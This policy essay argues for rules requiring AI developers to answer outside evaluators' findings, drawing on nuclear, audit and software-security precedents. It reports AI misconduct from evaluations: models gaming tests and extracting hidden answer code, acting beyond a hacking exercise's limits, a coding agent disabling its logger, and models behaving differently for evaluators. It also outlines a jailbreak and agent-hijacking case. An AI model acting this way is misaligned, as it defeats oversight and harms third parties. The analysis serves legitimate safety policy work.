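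AI developers have fixed security flaws fastest. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

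OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws CAISI found within one business day. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow 14 days just to describe a plan. A finding like this is easy to act on because CAISI could demonstrate the attack and OpenAI could check whether it still worked after the fix.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI over a longer period. From May 2025 it tried to get around the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and it submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also retrained the classifiers that detect dangerous conversations. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute retested the safeguards after each round of changes. This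 comes close to verified closure, because the people who found the problems also tried to break the fixes.

OpenAI says it "triaged" all of these reports, meaning it sorted them by importance, but doesn't say how many it fixed. According to OpenAI, the institute thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that breaking all of them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

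UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But OpenAI itself reported the one-day repair and the details of the fixes, in a post written to show how well the partnerships had worked.

### Jailbreaks that come back

Testing in 2026 showed that a single repair may resolve little. UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works for almost any forbidden request. It succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test and took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder.

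OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute was ready to test them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked, so the finding could not be confirmed as resolved.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the company's regular procedure for such reports, which is to reproduce each jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. According to a summary of the card by the security firm Penligent, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

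Suppose five rounds each produced one jailbreak and one repair. OpenAI's fix rate would be 100%, but a sixth round would probably still produce a jailbreak. Device makers would call each repair a correction, because it leaves the cause in place.

OpenAI was also working on the cause. It added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer. It also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says the new safeguards for its largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models, but cause legitimate users some inconvenience. These measures may matter more than the individual repairs, but they don't give an evaluator a clear point at which to close the finding.

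### An answer within a day

On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had acted outside the limits of a hacking exercise. The institute had given the models internet access to download tools and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused a password-like token that another company's agent had left in public and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, though the attack didn't work.

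OpenAI (2026) published its response the next day. The response also covered an incident that Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, had reported on 29 July. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave them access. One model broke into a real website that happened to have the same address as the exercise's fictional target.

OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks", including how it agrees on the scope of a test, handles requests for internet access and decides when a test must stop. The list of subjects is reasonably specific for a response written within a few days, but OpenAI didn't commit to any particular change, so the promise is closer to deferring a decision than to making one.

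All of these promises concern testing arrangements rather than the model's readiness to go beyond its instructions, although OpenAI had written in July that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions users hadn't asked for. OpenAI had some reason to focus on testing, because UK AISI hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and Irregular's setup was wrong. Both evaluators acted on these findings about their own work. UK AISI stopped the related tests, and Irregular paused its evaluations and added safeguards.

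### Which findings get fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic acted fastest when it was easy to check whether they had fixed the problem. An attack on ChatGPT Agent can be retried to see if it still works, and METR can reread a paragraph to see if the gap in the reasoning is gone. The companies were slower, or did less, when responding required new research or would have given outsiders a standard to hold them to, as publishing the thresholds for High capability would have done.

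Developers have sometimes acted on outside criticism even when doing so was inconvenient or unflattering. OpenAI strengthened its simulated attacker shortly before a launch, and Anthropic investigated its own training and reported an answer that reflected worse on it than the first. Both companies had invited the criticism, which may partly explain why they took it seriously.

That is also why these cases can't show what share of findings the industry fixes. They come from two companies that chose to work with these evaluators, and in several cases METR needed the company's approval to publish. If a company received 50 findings and fixed ten, it could publish an impressive account of those ten, and readers couldn't find out about the other 40.

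## Does a duty to answer lead developers to restrict evaluators?

OpenAI and Anthropic could have avoided every finding in those reviews by not asking for a review. Doubters expect developers to forgo reviews more often once they have to answer every finding, because the easiest way to limit the extra work is to allow fewer findings. A developer could give evaluators ten days instead of six weeks, put some questions off limits, hire a more lenient evaluator, or keep a model inside the company and never offer it for review.

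Any of these could hide a problem. The coding agent switched off its logger in nine of 200 tasks, or 4.5%. An evaluator with time for only 20 similar tasks would have about a 40% chance of never seeing it happen.

Developers have more reason to restrict evaluators when answering findings takes more work. If shorter testing avoids 30 findings and each reply takes half a day, the company saves 15 days of work, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. It would save far more by avoiding the repairs, launch delays, bad publicity and lawsuits that can follow a finding. A duty to answer that lets developers decline to fix a problem should therefore reduce evaluators' access less than a duty to fix would, unless the answers are likely to be used in court.

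If the doubters are right, evaluators' access should shrink after a duty begins, and those whose findings need an answer should lose more than others. The record in AI is too short to check this, but an American nuclear safety board has worked with such a duty in place for decades.

### The Energy Department and its nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board watches over the sites where the US Energy Department builds and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste. Congress created it in 1988 without the power to set rules or impose fines. Instead, as GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) explains, the Secretary of Energy must accept or reject each of the Board's recommendations in writing, in whole or in part, and publish the response and its reasoning. The department must also write an implementation plan for anything the Secretary accepts.

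For most of its history, the Board had generous access. The law entitled it to "ready access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considered necessary, and a departmental manual required staff to cooperate fully. The Board kept inspectors permanently at five sites.

Some in the department thought the Board had too much influence. In 2006 the Secretary reminded staff not to confuse the Board's advice with authority. A commission reported in 2015 that laboratories sometimes mistook the Board's passing observations for formal recommendations. In April 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the department had let the Board become its regulator in practice, even for work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

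By then the White House had told agencies to look for regulations to cut, and the department treated its manual as one of them. In September 2017 the deputy secretary approved a "realignment" with the Board that was meant to make the laboratories cheaper and more efficient. The Board asked for a draft of the new rules in December and received one the following April, 18 days before the department issued them as Order 140.1.

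The order narrowed the Board's access in several ways:

- The law gave the Board what "the Board considers necessary". The order kept "necessary" but dropped "the Board considers", which left the department to decide.
- Staff could withhold drafts and keep the Board out of meetings where officials were still making up their minds.
- The order did not apply to facilities that the department had placed in its lower hazard categories.
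- It defined public safety as the safety of people outside the site, which excluded the workers.

The Board's staff estimated that the order could limit their oversight to 29% of the department's defence nuclear facilities, according to slides from the DNFSB (2018). They expected to have no role at the underground waste repository in New Mexico. At Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, officials stopped letting Board staff into safety deliberations that the staff had attended since the 1990s. Joyce Connery, a Board member, said staff at a site she did not name had been turned away from meetings "two times in a row" (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

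The Secretary denied in December 2018 that the order reduced the Board's legal authority or prevented it from doing its work. GAO disagreed, finding that several of the order's provisions conflicted with the law or did not appear in it.

Congress settled most of the dispute in December 2019. It promised the Board "prompt and unfettered access", confirmed that this access covered deliberations and facilities in every hazard category, and added protecting workers to the Board's mission. It also required both sides to report to Congress every six months on refusals of access. The department replaced the order in June 2020. ExchangeMonitor's *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding* describes a later agreement in which the department agreed to restrict access only in limited cases, such as when a Board representative lacked a security clearance.

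#### Whether the duty caused the restriction

The duty to answer can't explain the timing, because it had applied for about 30 years and did not change in 2018. But now the White House wanted fewer regulations and the department's leaders wanted cheaper laboratories.

The duty may still have fed the resentment, because the laboratory directors complained that the department did too much in response to recommendations, applying advice about dangerous weapons facilities to places it wasn't written for. But the Secretary could have rejected a recommendation, or accepted it for some sites only, and explained why. On workers' safety, which the order tried to remove from the Board's remit, the department had accepted all seven recommendations that GAO identified. Rejecting more recommendations might have addressed the directors' complaint without excluding anyone from meetings.

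Restricting contact was also a poor way to save work. Under the old manual, officials talked to the Board's staff while drafting an implementation plan. After the order, they wrote a plan for a 2019 recommendation about Pantex without consulting the staff. The Board found that the plan didn't address the problem, and the department had to write another. An AI developer that limits contact with its evaluator might likewise spend three weeks moving a logger and then learn that the evaluator was worried about something else.

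### Inspectors general and the records they couldn't see

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal agencies from within, went through a similar dispute. Agencies have to answer the inspectors' audit recommendations under the same White House rules that cover GAO's. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave inspectors general access to all of their agency's records.

In 2010 the FBI began withholding some records from the Justice Department's inspector general. It argued that other laws restricted access to grand jury, wiretap and credit report material, and that the Inspector General Act of 1978 didn't override them. The Peace Corps similarly withheld details of sexual assaults on volunteers, citing a 2011 law meant to protect the victims. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about such refusals. The Justice Department's own lawyers largely sided with the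 FBI in July 2015.

Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016. An inspector general now has access despite any other law, unless Congress has passed one that names the inspector general and expressly limits that access.

The FBI case is weak support for the doubters. The duty to answer audits was decades old when the FBI started withholding records, and the disputed records mattered mostly to investigations rather than routine audits. Officials who dislike scrutiny could have used privacy law as an excuse whether or not anyone had to answer an audit. The outcome is more useful as a lesson in how to write a right of access than as evidence of what threatens it. An AI developer could easily make the FBI's argument, because the best evidence of how a model behaves is often in customers' private conversations.

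### How Chilean agencies avoided the auditors' checklist

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studies purchases by public bodies in Chile, such as hospitals, schools and ministries. It has a good comparison group, which neither American dispute had. An official who needs new beds can hold an open auction or, with a permitted justification, buy directly from a chosen supplier. The government wanted more auctions because they are more transparent and competitive.

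In 2011 and 2012 the national audit office used a secret score to help choose which bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it. The share of their budgets they then spent through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share they spent through direct purchases was 6 to 8 points higher. Since the cutoff changed whether a body was audited in fewer than one case in five, the effect of an audit was probably much larger. Dividing the differences in spending by the difference in the chance of an audit suggests an effect of about 40 to 50 points, but the researchers warn that this estimate is unreliable.

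The auditors' checklist may explain the extra direct purchases. It had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for a direct purchase. For the study, the audit office recorded its checks on 105 contracts in more detail. Auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct purchases, and auditors recorded twice as many faults in them. An official who wanted a clean audit could therefore hold fewer auctions. More than half of the extra direct purchases went through as "emergencies", a justification that is easy to overuse and hard to check afterwards.

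Officials disliked being found at fault partly because it meant answering the auditors. Audited bodies could reply to the preliminary report, explaining what had gone wrong and how they would fix it. The officials responsible usually had to explain themselves to their superiors first. Formal punishments were fairly rare, but 73% of the officials surveyed thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year.

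The Chilean study is the best evidence that organisations rearrange their work to produce fewer findings. It doesn't isolate the effect of having to reply to findings, because the audited bodies went through the whole audit and the others mostly went through none of it. The officials also changed their work so that there was less to find, rather than restricting the auditors' access, and the effect had roughly halved by the second year.

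AI developers could respond in the same way wherever a rule gives them a choice. If an evaluator ran 50 tests on a new model and five on an update, a company would have a reason to call its next release an update. Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies that would also apply to AI developers. An auditor can check the same number of steps whichever route an organisation takes, examine the reason given for the shorter route more closely, or audit organisations more often if they use that route a lot.

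### New York City's hiring law

An organisation can avoid findings altogether by deciding that it doesn't have to be audited, as New York City found with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has regulated software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must tell applicants about it. They must also pay for an independent audit each year, showing how often the software favours applicants of one sex or race over another, and post the results online.

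For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Most of the others may have been obeying the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same product can disagree about whether the law covers them, and no outsider can tell which is right. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York.

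Some employers had results and kept them private. In a companion study, auditors said clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer posted a report and then took it down. That report included scores below 0.8, which means the software selected one group less than 80% as often as the most favoured group. American regulators treat this as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 scores in the reports that remained online were below 0.8, although auditors said much of the software on the market would fail the test.

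Local Law 144 does not require employers to answer findings or fix anything. It does require them to publish findings, which could help an applicant sue them. A company could rationally decide that a fine of up to $1,500 a day was a smaller risk than publishing. This suggests that legal exposure can lead companies to withhold findings even when they do not have to answer them, and a written reply available to a court might add to that exposure.

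Weak enforcement made hiding easy because the city relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software has scored them. 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces a newsletter in which the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, said that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their software nor an audit. The comptroller's review of the law's first two years called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. Evidently, someone willing to look could find more, even without the power to search a company's computers.

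### How much evaluators could see of frontier models

The developers of the largest AI models decide for themselves whom to let in. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the access that eight of them gave to outside evaluators. It relied heavily on what the companies said in their own documents and survey replies. Five described some outside testing:

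| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Early versions of the model | Evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, with company approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | The normal model with safety filters off | Google wrote the reports |
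| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators, without approval once the model was out |

The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Reports of long access are also hard to trust when nobody can confirm them. xAI reported the longest access period in the table, but neither xAI nor Google named its evaluators. OpenAI named nine, but they finished their tests only after GPT-5 was in wide use inside the company.

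None of these companies had a general duty to answer evaluators' findings, yet they kept testing short and controlled publication, presumably to meet launch dates, protect trade secrets and avoid surprises in the press. OpenAI's limits on what reviewers of gpt-oss could recommend date from the same summer. If similar limits appear under a future law, that alone won't show that the law caused them.

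Access has also widened without such a duty. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed gpt-oss, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. METR ran its own tests and also used results OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The supplied results helped METR conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models at software and research.

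METR published unflattering findings about Sol. The model exploited weaknesses in the tests more often than any public model METR had examined in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR also tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. OpenAI had allowed the evaluation knowing that METR might publish findings like these.

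METR's work with Anthropic went further in some respects, since METR could question the company about how it had trained its models and publish reviews of successive drafts. The UK AI Security Institute received non-public tools from both companies. These examples suggest that a few trusted evaluators gained more access between 2025 and 2026. They can't establish an industry-wide trend, because companies don't publish the length and depth of access in a form that allows fair comparison between models.

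They also can't settle what would happen after a duty to answer began. A company that gives evaluators access voluntarily can withdraw it, and might do so if it were legally required to answer every remark they made. The European Union's voluntary code of practice offers some protection, because its signatories agree to give evaluators enough time, money and information, and access that can include a model's internal activity and written reasoning. But a signatory may go without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

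### Making access a separate duty

For both the nuclear board and the inspectors general, Congress kept the duty to answer unchanged and strengthened the right of access. The July text of the FRONTIER Act includes both from the start. A very large developer must give its licensed assessor, the IVO, timely access on request to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Refusing carries the same daily penalty as failing to reply, and the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance.

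This would close some of the loopholes. The bill identifies very large developers by their revenue and their spending on AI, which are much harder to dispute than how much weight an employer gives to a score. A developer couldn't avoid an assessment by keeping a model in-house, because the U.S. House of Representatives text also covers risks from internal use. It also couldn't ask for just a quick review once a year, because the IVO decides how often to report and must do so at least every six months.

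The older disputes point to two ways a developer could use this wording to restrict an IVO's access. First, the text doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. The nuclear board's law gave that decision to the board, and the Energy Department's order took it away by leaving out "the Board considers". If an IVO asked for a month of customer logs to check how often the coding agent stops its logger, the developer could reply that a week was enough, and the IVO would have to wait for a regulator or a court. Second, the access clause lacks the phrase that inspectors general eventually obtained, giving them access despite other laws. A developer could therefore cite a privacy law and withhold the logs altogether.

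As a second safeguard in such cases, the bill requires the IVO to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information, and the lead assessor to certify that the report omits nothing material. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the published copy, but it would struggle to argue that the length of a test is either. If the IVO asked for a month of logs and the developer allowed only a week, readers would learn about both the request and the limit.

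This kind of disclosure takes little effort and would let readers see when a restriction happened, which nobody could do in New York. But it doesn't recover the missing evidence. A reader who sees that the IVO examined only a week of logs still doesn't know what the other three weeks contained. BDO disclosed that it gave no opinion on ten of X's obligations, and X still had nothing to answer on any of them.

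X had also changed auditors after a critical first report, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their IVO too. The bill includes safeguards against developers simply choosing the most lenient one. IVOs would have to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. An IVO that missed a serious failing could lose its licence, so leniency would be risky for the IVO too. Whether that risk outweighed the wish to keep a client would depend on how often the Under Secretary ordered a second assessment to check the first.

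## What a disposition requirement for AI development would need

The reboiler at Geismar stayed in place for the 12 years in which Williams mishandled its valves, so anyone who doubted the paperwork could have inspected it. An AI developer, by contrast, may withdraw a faulty model before anyone has checked the repair. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the surrounding software, and people start using the models differently.

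Withdrawing a model doesn't get rid of the fault, because developers tend to train the next model with much the same methods. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in OpenAI's models however many the company fixed. More training often makes a fault rarer without removing it, so calling it "fixed" means little without saying how often it still occurs. A repair can also cause other problems. For example, training against suspicious thoughts can teach a model to hide them. A company's own engineers may also use a model for weeks before any customer does, sometimes giving it permission to change the company's code.

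The older regimes still supply most of what a workable rule needs, but they have no way to track a finding from one model to the next.

### Which findings need a full answer

Developers should have to give a full answer, with a decision, reasons, an owner and a date, only for serious findings. For minor ones, it would be enough to mark each as fixed, deferred or declined in a shared list. Device makers that open an investigation for every complaint have too little time for any of them, and Developer B got its 95% fix rate by spending its time on small repairs.

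The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came to a similar view about software. It keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 CISA directive that set this requirement, is based on a study that found attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws. CISA didn't want agencies spending time on thousands of flaws that might never matter. In June 2026 it updated that directive and an older one with a single new directive that has agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones, according to CISA (2026).

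CISA can see which flaws attackers use, but an AI evaluator has to predict, so the severity rating is a judgement that determines how much work follows. The evaluator should set the first rating, because a developer with a launch date would be tempted to downgrade serious findings, as F-35 officials may have been. The developer could contest a rating, but the record would keep both versions, and the developer would still have to answer in full unless the evaluator or the regulator agreed to the change.

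Evaluators also have a reason to exaggerate, since nobody blames them for a warning that proves unfounded. If 20 of 200 findings are serious but an evaluator rates 60 that way, the work of answering serious findings triples. Published definitions of each severity level would help, as would a regulator who compared how different evaluators rate similar faults.

Minor findings belong on the list because they can combine into something serious, as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent did. With a list, the next tester can try the combinations.

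The duty to answer findings should begin with the evaluator's final report, so that early conversations stay frank. The report should also list, in one line each, the problems the company fixed during testing, so that readers can tell a quick repair from a finding that lawyers persuaded the evaluator to drop.

### Refusing, accepting and retesting

The FRONTIER Act needs a clause setting out when developers may refuse a recommendation. The rules for American chemical plants are a good model. A plant may decline a recommendation if the finding is mistaken, the measure is unnecessary to protect workers, the plant's own alternative is just as good, or the measure is infeasible. For AI, the second ground should cover everyone the system might harm, not just workers. A developer that refuses on any of the first three grounds is claiming that people are safe enough already, but one that calls a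 measure infeasible is conceding that the danger remains. It should therefore have to sign a risk acceptance as well. Otherwise, developers will routinely reject expensive measures as infeasible.

The evaluator should be able to record its disagreement, as US accident investigators do with their grades, but not to overrule the developer. This can be unfair to a company that is right but carries a bad grade for months. The natural remedy is for the evaluator to formally withdraw a finding when the developer persuades it, as the investigators do with their recommendations. An evaluator that never withdrew anything would deserve some suspicion.

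#### The signature

A risk acceptance should be signed by an executive with the power to stop the release. It should specify the model, users and permissions it covers, and expire on a set date or when any of these changes. Large developers probably have a suitable executive, because the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the annual compliance auditor to assess how a developer designates and empowers the senior people responsible for its safety framework.

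Executives who fear lawsuits may refuse to sign risk acceptances, and their staff will then classify every finding as a deferral. A deferral that passes its date should therefore become a risk acceptance and need a signature. Other executives may sign 50 acceptances a month without reading them. If only serious findings need a signature, they have a chance of reading them. Even an executive who reads them can decide badly, as the officials behind BreEZe did, but the signature still shows who made the decision.

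#### The retest

Someone who didn't work on the fix should retest each repaired model, using tasks that the people who made the fix haven't seen. A fix may make a fault rarer without eliminating it, so the developer's answer should state a target, such as an agent that stops its logger in fewer than 1% of tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 299 runs in a row without a failure, because an agent that failed in exactly 1% of tasks would have just under a 5% chance of producing that result. For a target of 0.1%, the evaluator would need 2,995 runs. Scoring that many runs is cheap if a computer can do it but very expensive if it takes a biologist.

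The model may also behave better for an evaluator than for a customer. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models gave AI lab employees more cautious answers. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. A retest of the logger should therefore look like an ordinary customer's job. The evaluator should also rerun some unrelated tests to check whether the repair has broken anything else.

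Developers can fairly object that this nearly doubles the testing. For moderately severe findings, a separate team inside the company could do the retest, and an outsider could repeat a random sample. A random sample can easily miss a single bad fix, so an outsider needs to retest every fix for the few flaws that could kill people.

### What deadlines did for software flaws

Software security has unusually good data on deadlines. Bitsight (2024), a security ratings company, compared how quickly organisations fixed flaws on CISA's list with how quickly they fixed others. The study covered 1.4 million organisations, according to The Register. The Record reports a median of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the rest.

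Deadlines can't explain the whole gap, because CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies, which typically get 21 days. The private organisations in the sample were free to ignore them, so for those organisations the comparison shows, at most, the effect of an official warning.

Even that effect is probably smaller than the medians suggest. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are using it and a remedy exists, and either fact would speed up repairs even without the list. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones, but fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether listed or not. This fits the case for requiring full answers only to serious findings, since a warning seems to change little when the recipient doesn't think the problem is dangerous.

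And 174 days is slow, given that 42% of the flaws attackers use are exploited on the day they become public and 75% within 28 days, according to CISA. The new directive gives agencies 3 to 60 days, depending on the flaw, and requires them to validate and track their repairs, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

More activity doesn't necessarily help either. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys looked at four years of data on CISA's list. Security teams closed 6.5 times as many repair tickets, yet the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%. Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws and benefits from alarming its customers, but doubters would predict the same pattern for a rule that counted closures. Abbasi also examined 52 flaws that attackers had weaponized, about half of them before any patch existed.

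In those cases a deadline for repair is useless, and the only protection is to limit what the flaw can affect. An AI rule should therefore set a short deadline for containing a serious problem and a longer one for repairing it. The developer might have two days to revoke the coding agent's permission to stop other programs, and until June to move the logger. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day, so two days seems reasonable for a fault that a tester can demonstrate and an engineer can block. For a fault that takes research to understand, containment may mean serving fewer users for a while, which is expensive.

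#### Google's 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, relies on publicity to get them fixed. It reports a flaw privately to the company responsible, waits 90 days and then publishes, whether or not a fix exists. A company that has nearly finished a fix can get another 14 days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the company normally gets only seven days in all. Since 2021, Project Zero has also held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix, so that people can install it.

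According to Google, companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) that the team reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. The high fix rate suggests that companies take the threat seriously. The faster repairs are harder to credit to the deadline, because it stayed at 90 days throughout and Google had no comparison group of companies without a deadline.

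The threat works much like the American audit regulator's 12-month rule, but with a far shorter wait. AI developers would also need a wait shorter than 12 months, because many models don't stay in service that long. But publishing the flaw, as Project Zero does in its final step, would be reckless for AI, because a published jailbreak may keep working, with small changes, against the next model, while a software patch usually fixes a flaw permanently.

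### A successor ships on day 20

Suppose an IVO reports the logger finding about Model A while the developer is preparing to replace it with Model B, which behaves the same way. The table shows what happens to the finding at the bill's deadlines of 14, 7 and 30 days, first under the July text and then with a few added clauses.

| Day | July text | With the added clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO's report reaches the developer and the Under Secretary | The finding also gets a permanent number |
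| 10 | All the company's engineers start using Model B, and no answer is due | An executive signs a 30-day risk acceptance for Model B, or the engineers wait |
| 14 | The developer promises to move Model A's logger by day 60 | The promise has to cover both models |
| 20 | Model B goes on sale | Model B needs a passed retest or a signed acceptance that covers customers |
| 21 | The IVO signs an opinion that the plan for Model A is adequate | The IVO gives its opinion on both models |
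| 30 | The Under Secretary receives the developer's report | The report lists each model's status |
| 45 | The developer retires Model A and drops the repair | The finding stays open until Model B passes a retest |

On the left, the developer has met every deadline, but the IVO has approved a repair to a product that no longer exists. When Model B goes on sale, the developer must publish a report on it that includes the results of the developer's own risk assessments, but the report doesn't have to mention what the IVO found in Model A.

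Supplemental reports only partly solve this, because the IVO's seven-day deadline for sending one starts when it concludes that its earlier advice is out of date, not when the new model comes out. Suppose the IVO begins testing Model B on day 20 and needs three weeks to observe it stopping the logger. The IVO's report could arrive on day 48, the developer's reply on day 55 and the IVO's opinion on day 62. The Under Secretary might not see the developer's response until day 69, when customers have had Model B for seven weeks. If the IVO waits for its next regular report instead, the delay could be close to six months.

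A short clause can fix this by applying a serious finding to every model that takes over the same work, until someone who did not work on the fix has retested that model. The developer would have to answer within 14 days, or before the new model is released or used more widely inside the company, whichever comes first.

The bill already applies this idea to emergency orders. An order on a model also covers modified versions of it and later models that a developer trains in substantial part on its outputs. That wording wouldn't quite work for findings, because a developer could avoid it by training Model B from scratch. Asking whether the new model serves the same purpose as the old one is a vaguer test but harder to evade.

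#### Internal use

Pressure is growing to examine models before companies use them internally. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both kinds of deployment. The July FRONTIER Act covers internal use through a summary that developers send to the Under Secretary every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. Everything in the table happens within half of that three-month interval.

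"Wider" internal use needs a definition, or it will cover either two engineers trying a prototype or nothing. A rule could set the threshold at 100 employees, or at the point where the model can change the company's own code without a person approving each change. The second test is more useful because a few people running thousands of agents can do more damage than a whole office using the model for help with emails.

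#### What it costs to tie answers to a release

A developer should be able to sign a temporary acceptance of a finding, valid for 30 days, and release the model. Otherwise, developers will object that an evaluator can delay a launch by filing a finding the night before. With this option, the clause never blocks a release, but an executive has to state that the company is releasing the model with the fault in it. That takes an hour if the decision is defensible and longer if it isn't.

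A company that has to answer findings before release may put off outside testing until afterwards, when it can't disrupt the launch. The IVO's continuing right of access would limit this for the largest developers, provided it includes access to unreleased models. It would not stop companies from delaying tests by evaluators they invite voluntarily.

Carrying findings forward also makes the list grow. A developer that releases four models a year and has 20 serious findings open must run 80 retests a year, some of them for faults that nobody has seen for months. The developer could be allowed to drop a finding after two models in a row pass its retest, with some risk that the fault returns in a third.

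### What to publish, and what to protect

The July text lets a developer black out details of its own "risk-prevention mechanisms" in the published assessment. A logger is a risk-prevention mechanism, so a developer could remove the whole logger finding and cite security as the reason. The Under Secretary can review a redaction that looks too broad, but only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can request a review, not the evaluator or the public.

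Publication could be much safer, and also harder to abuse, if some facts about each serious finding were always public: its permanent number, a general category, the evaluator's rating, the decision, the due date and the result of the retest. The method of attack would stay secret until the developer had fixed the problem, and for longer if the same method might work on other models. Readers would then know enough to ask about, for example, a serious monitoring problem in Model A that had a June deadline and failed its retest, without learning how to switch off a log.

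Even a bare list could help attackers, since an entry reading "biological safeguards, serious, unfixed" shows them where to look. The regulator could let a developer delay publishing such an entry for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, as long as the government sees it immediately. Developers will want many more exceptions. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the right to publish their findings. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged and proprietary material but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She has a point, and a fixed list of facts that must be public would reduce disputes over what to redact.

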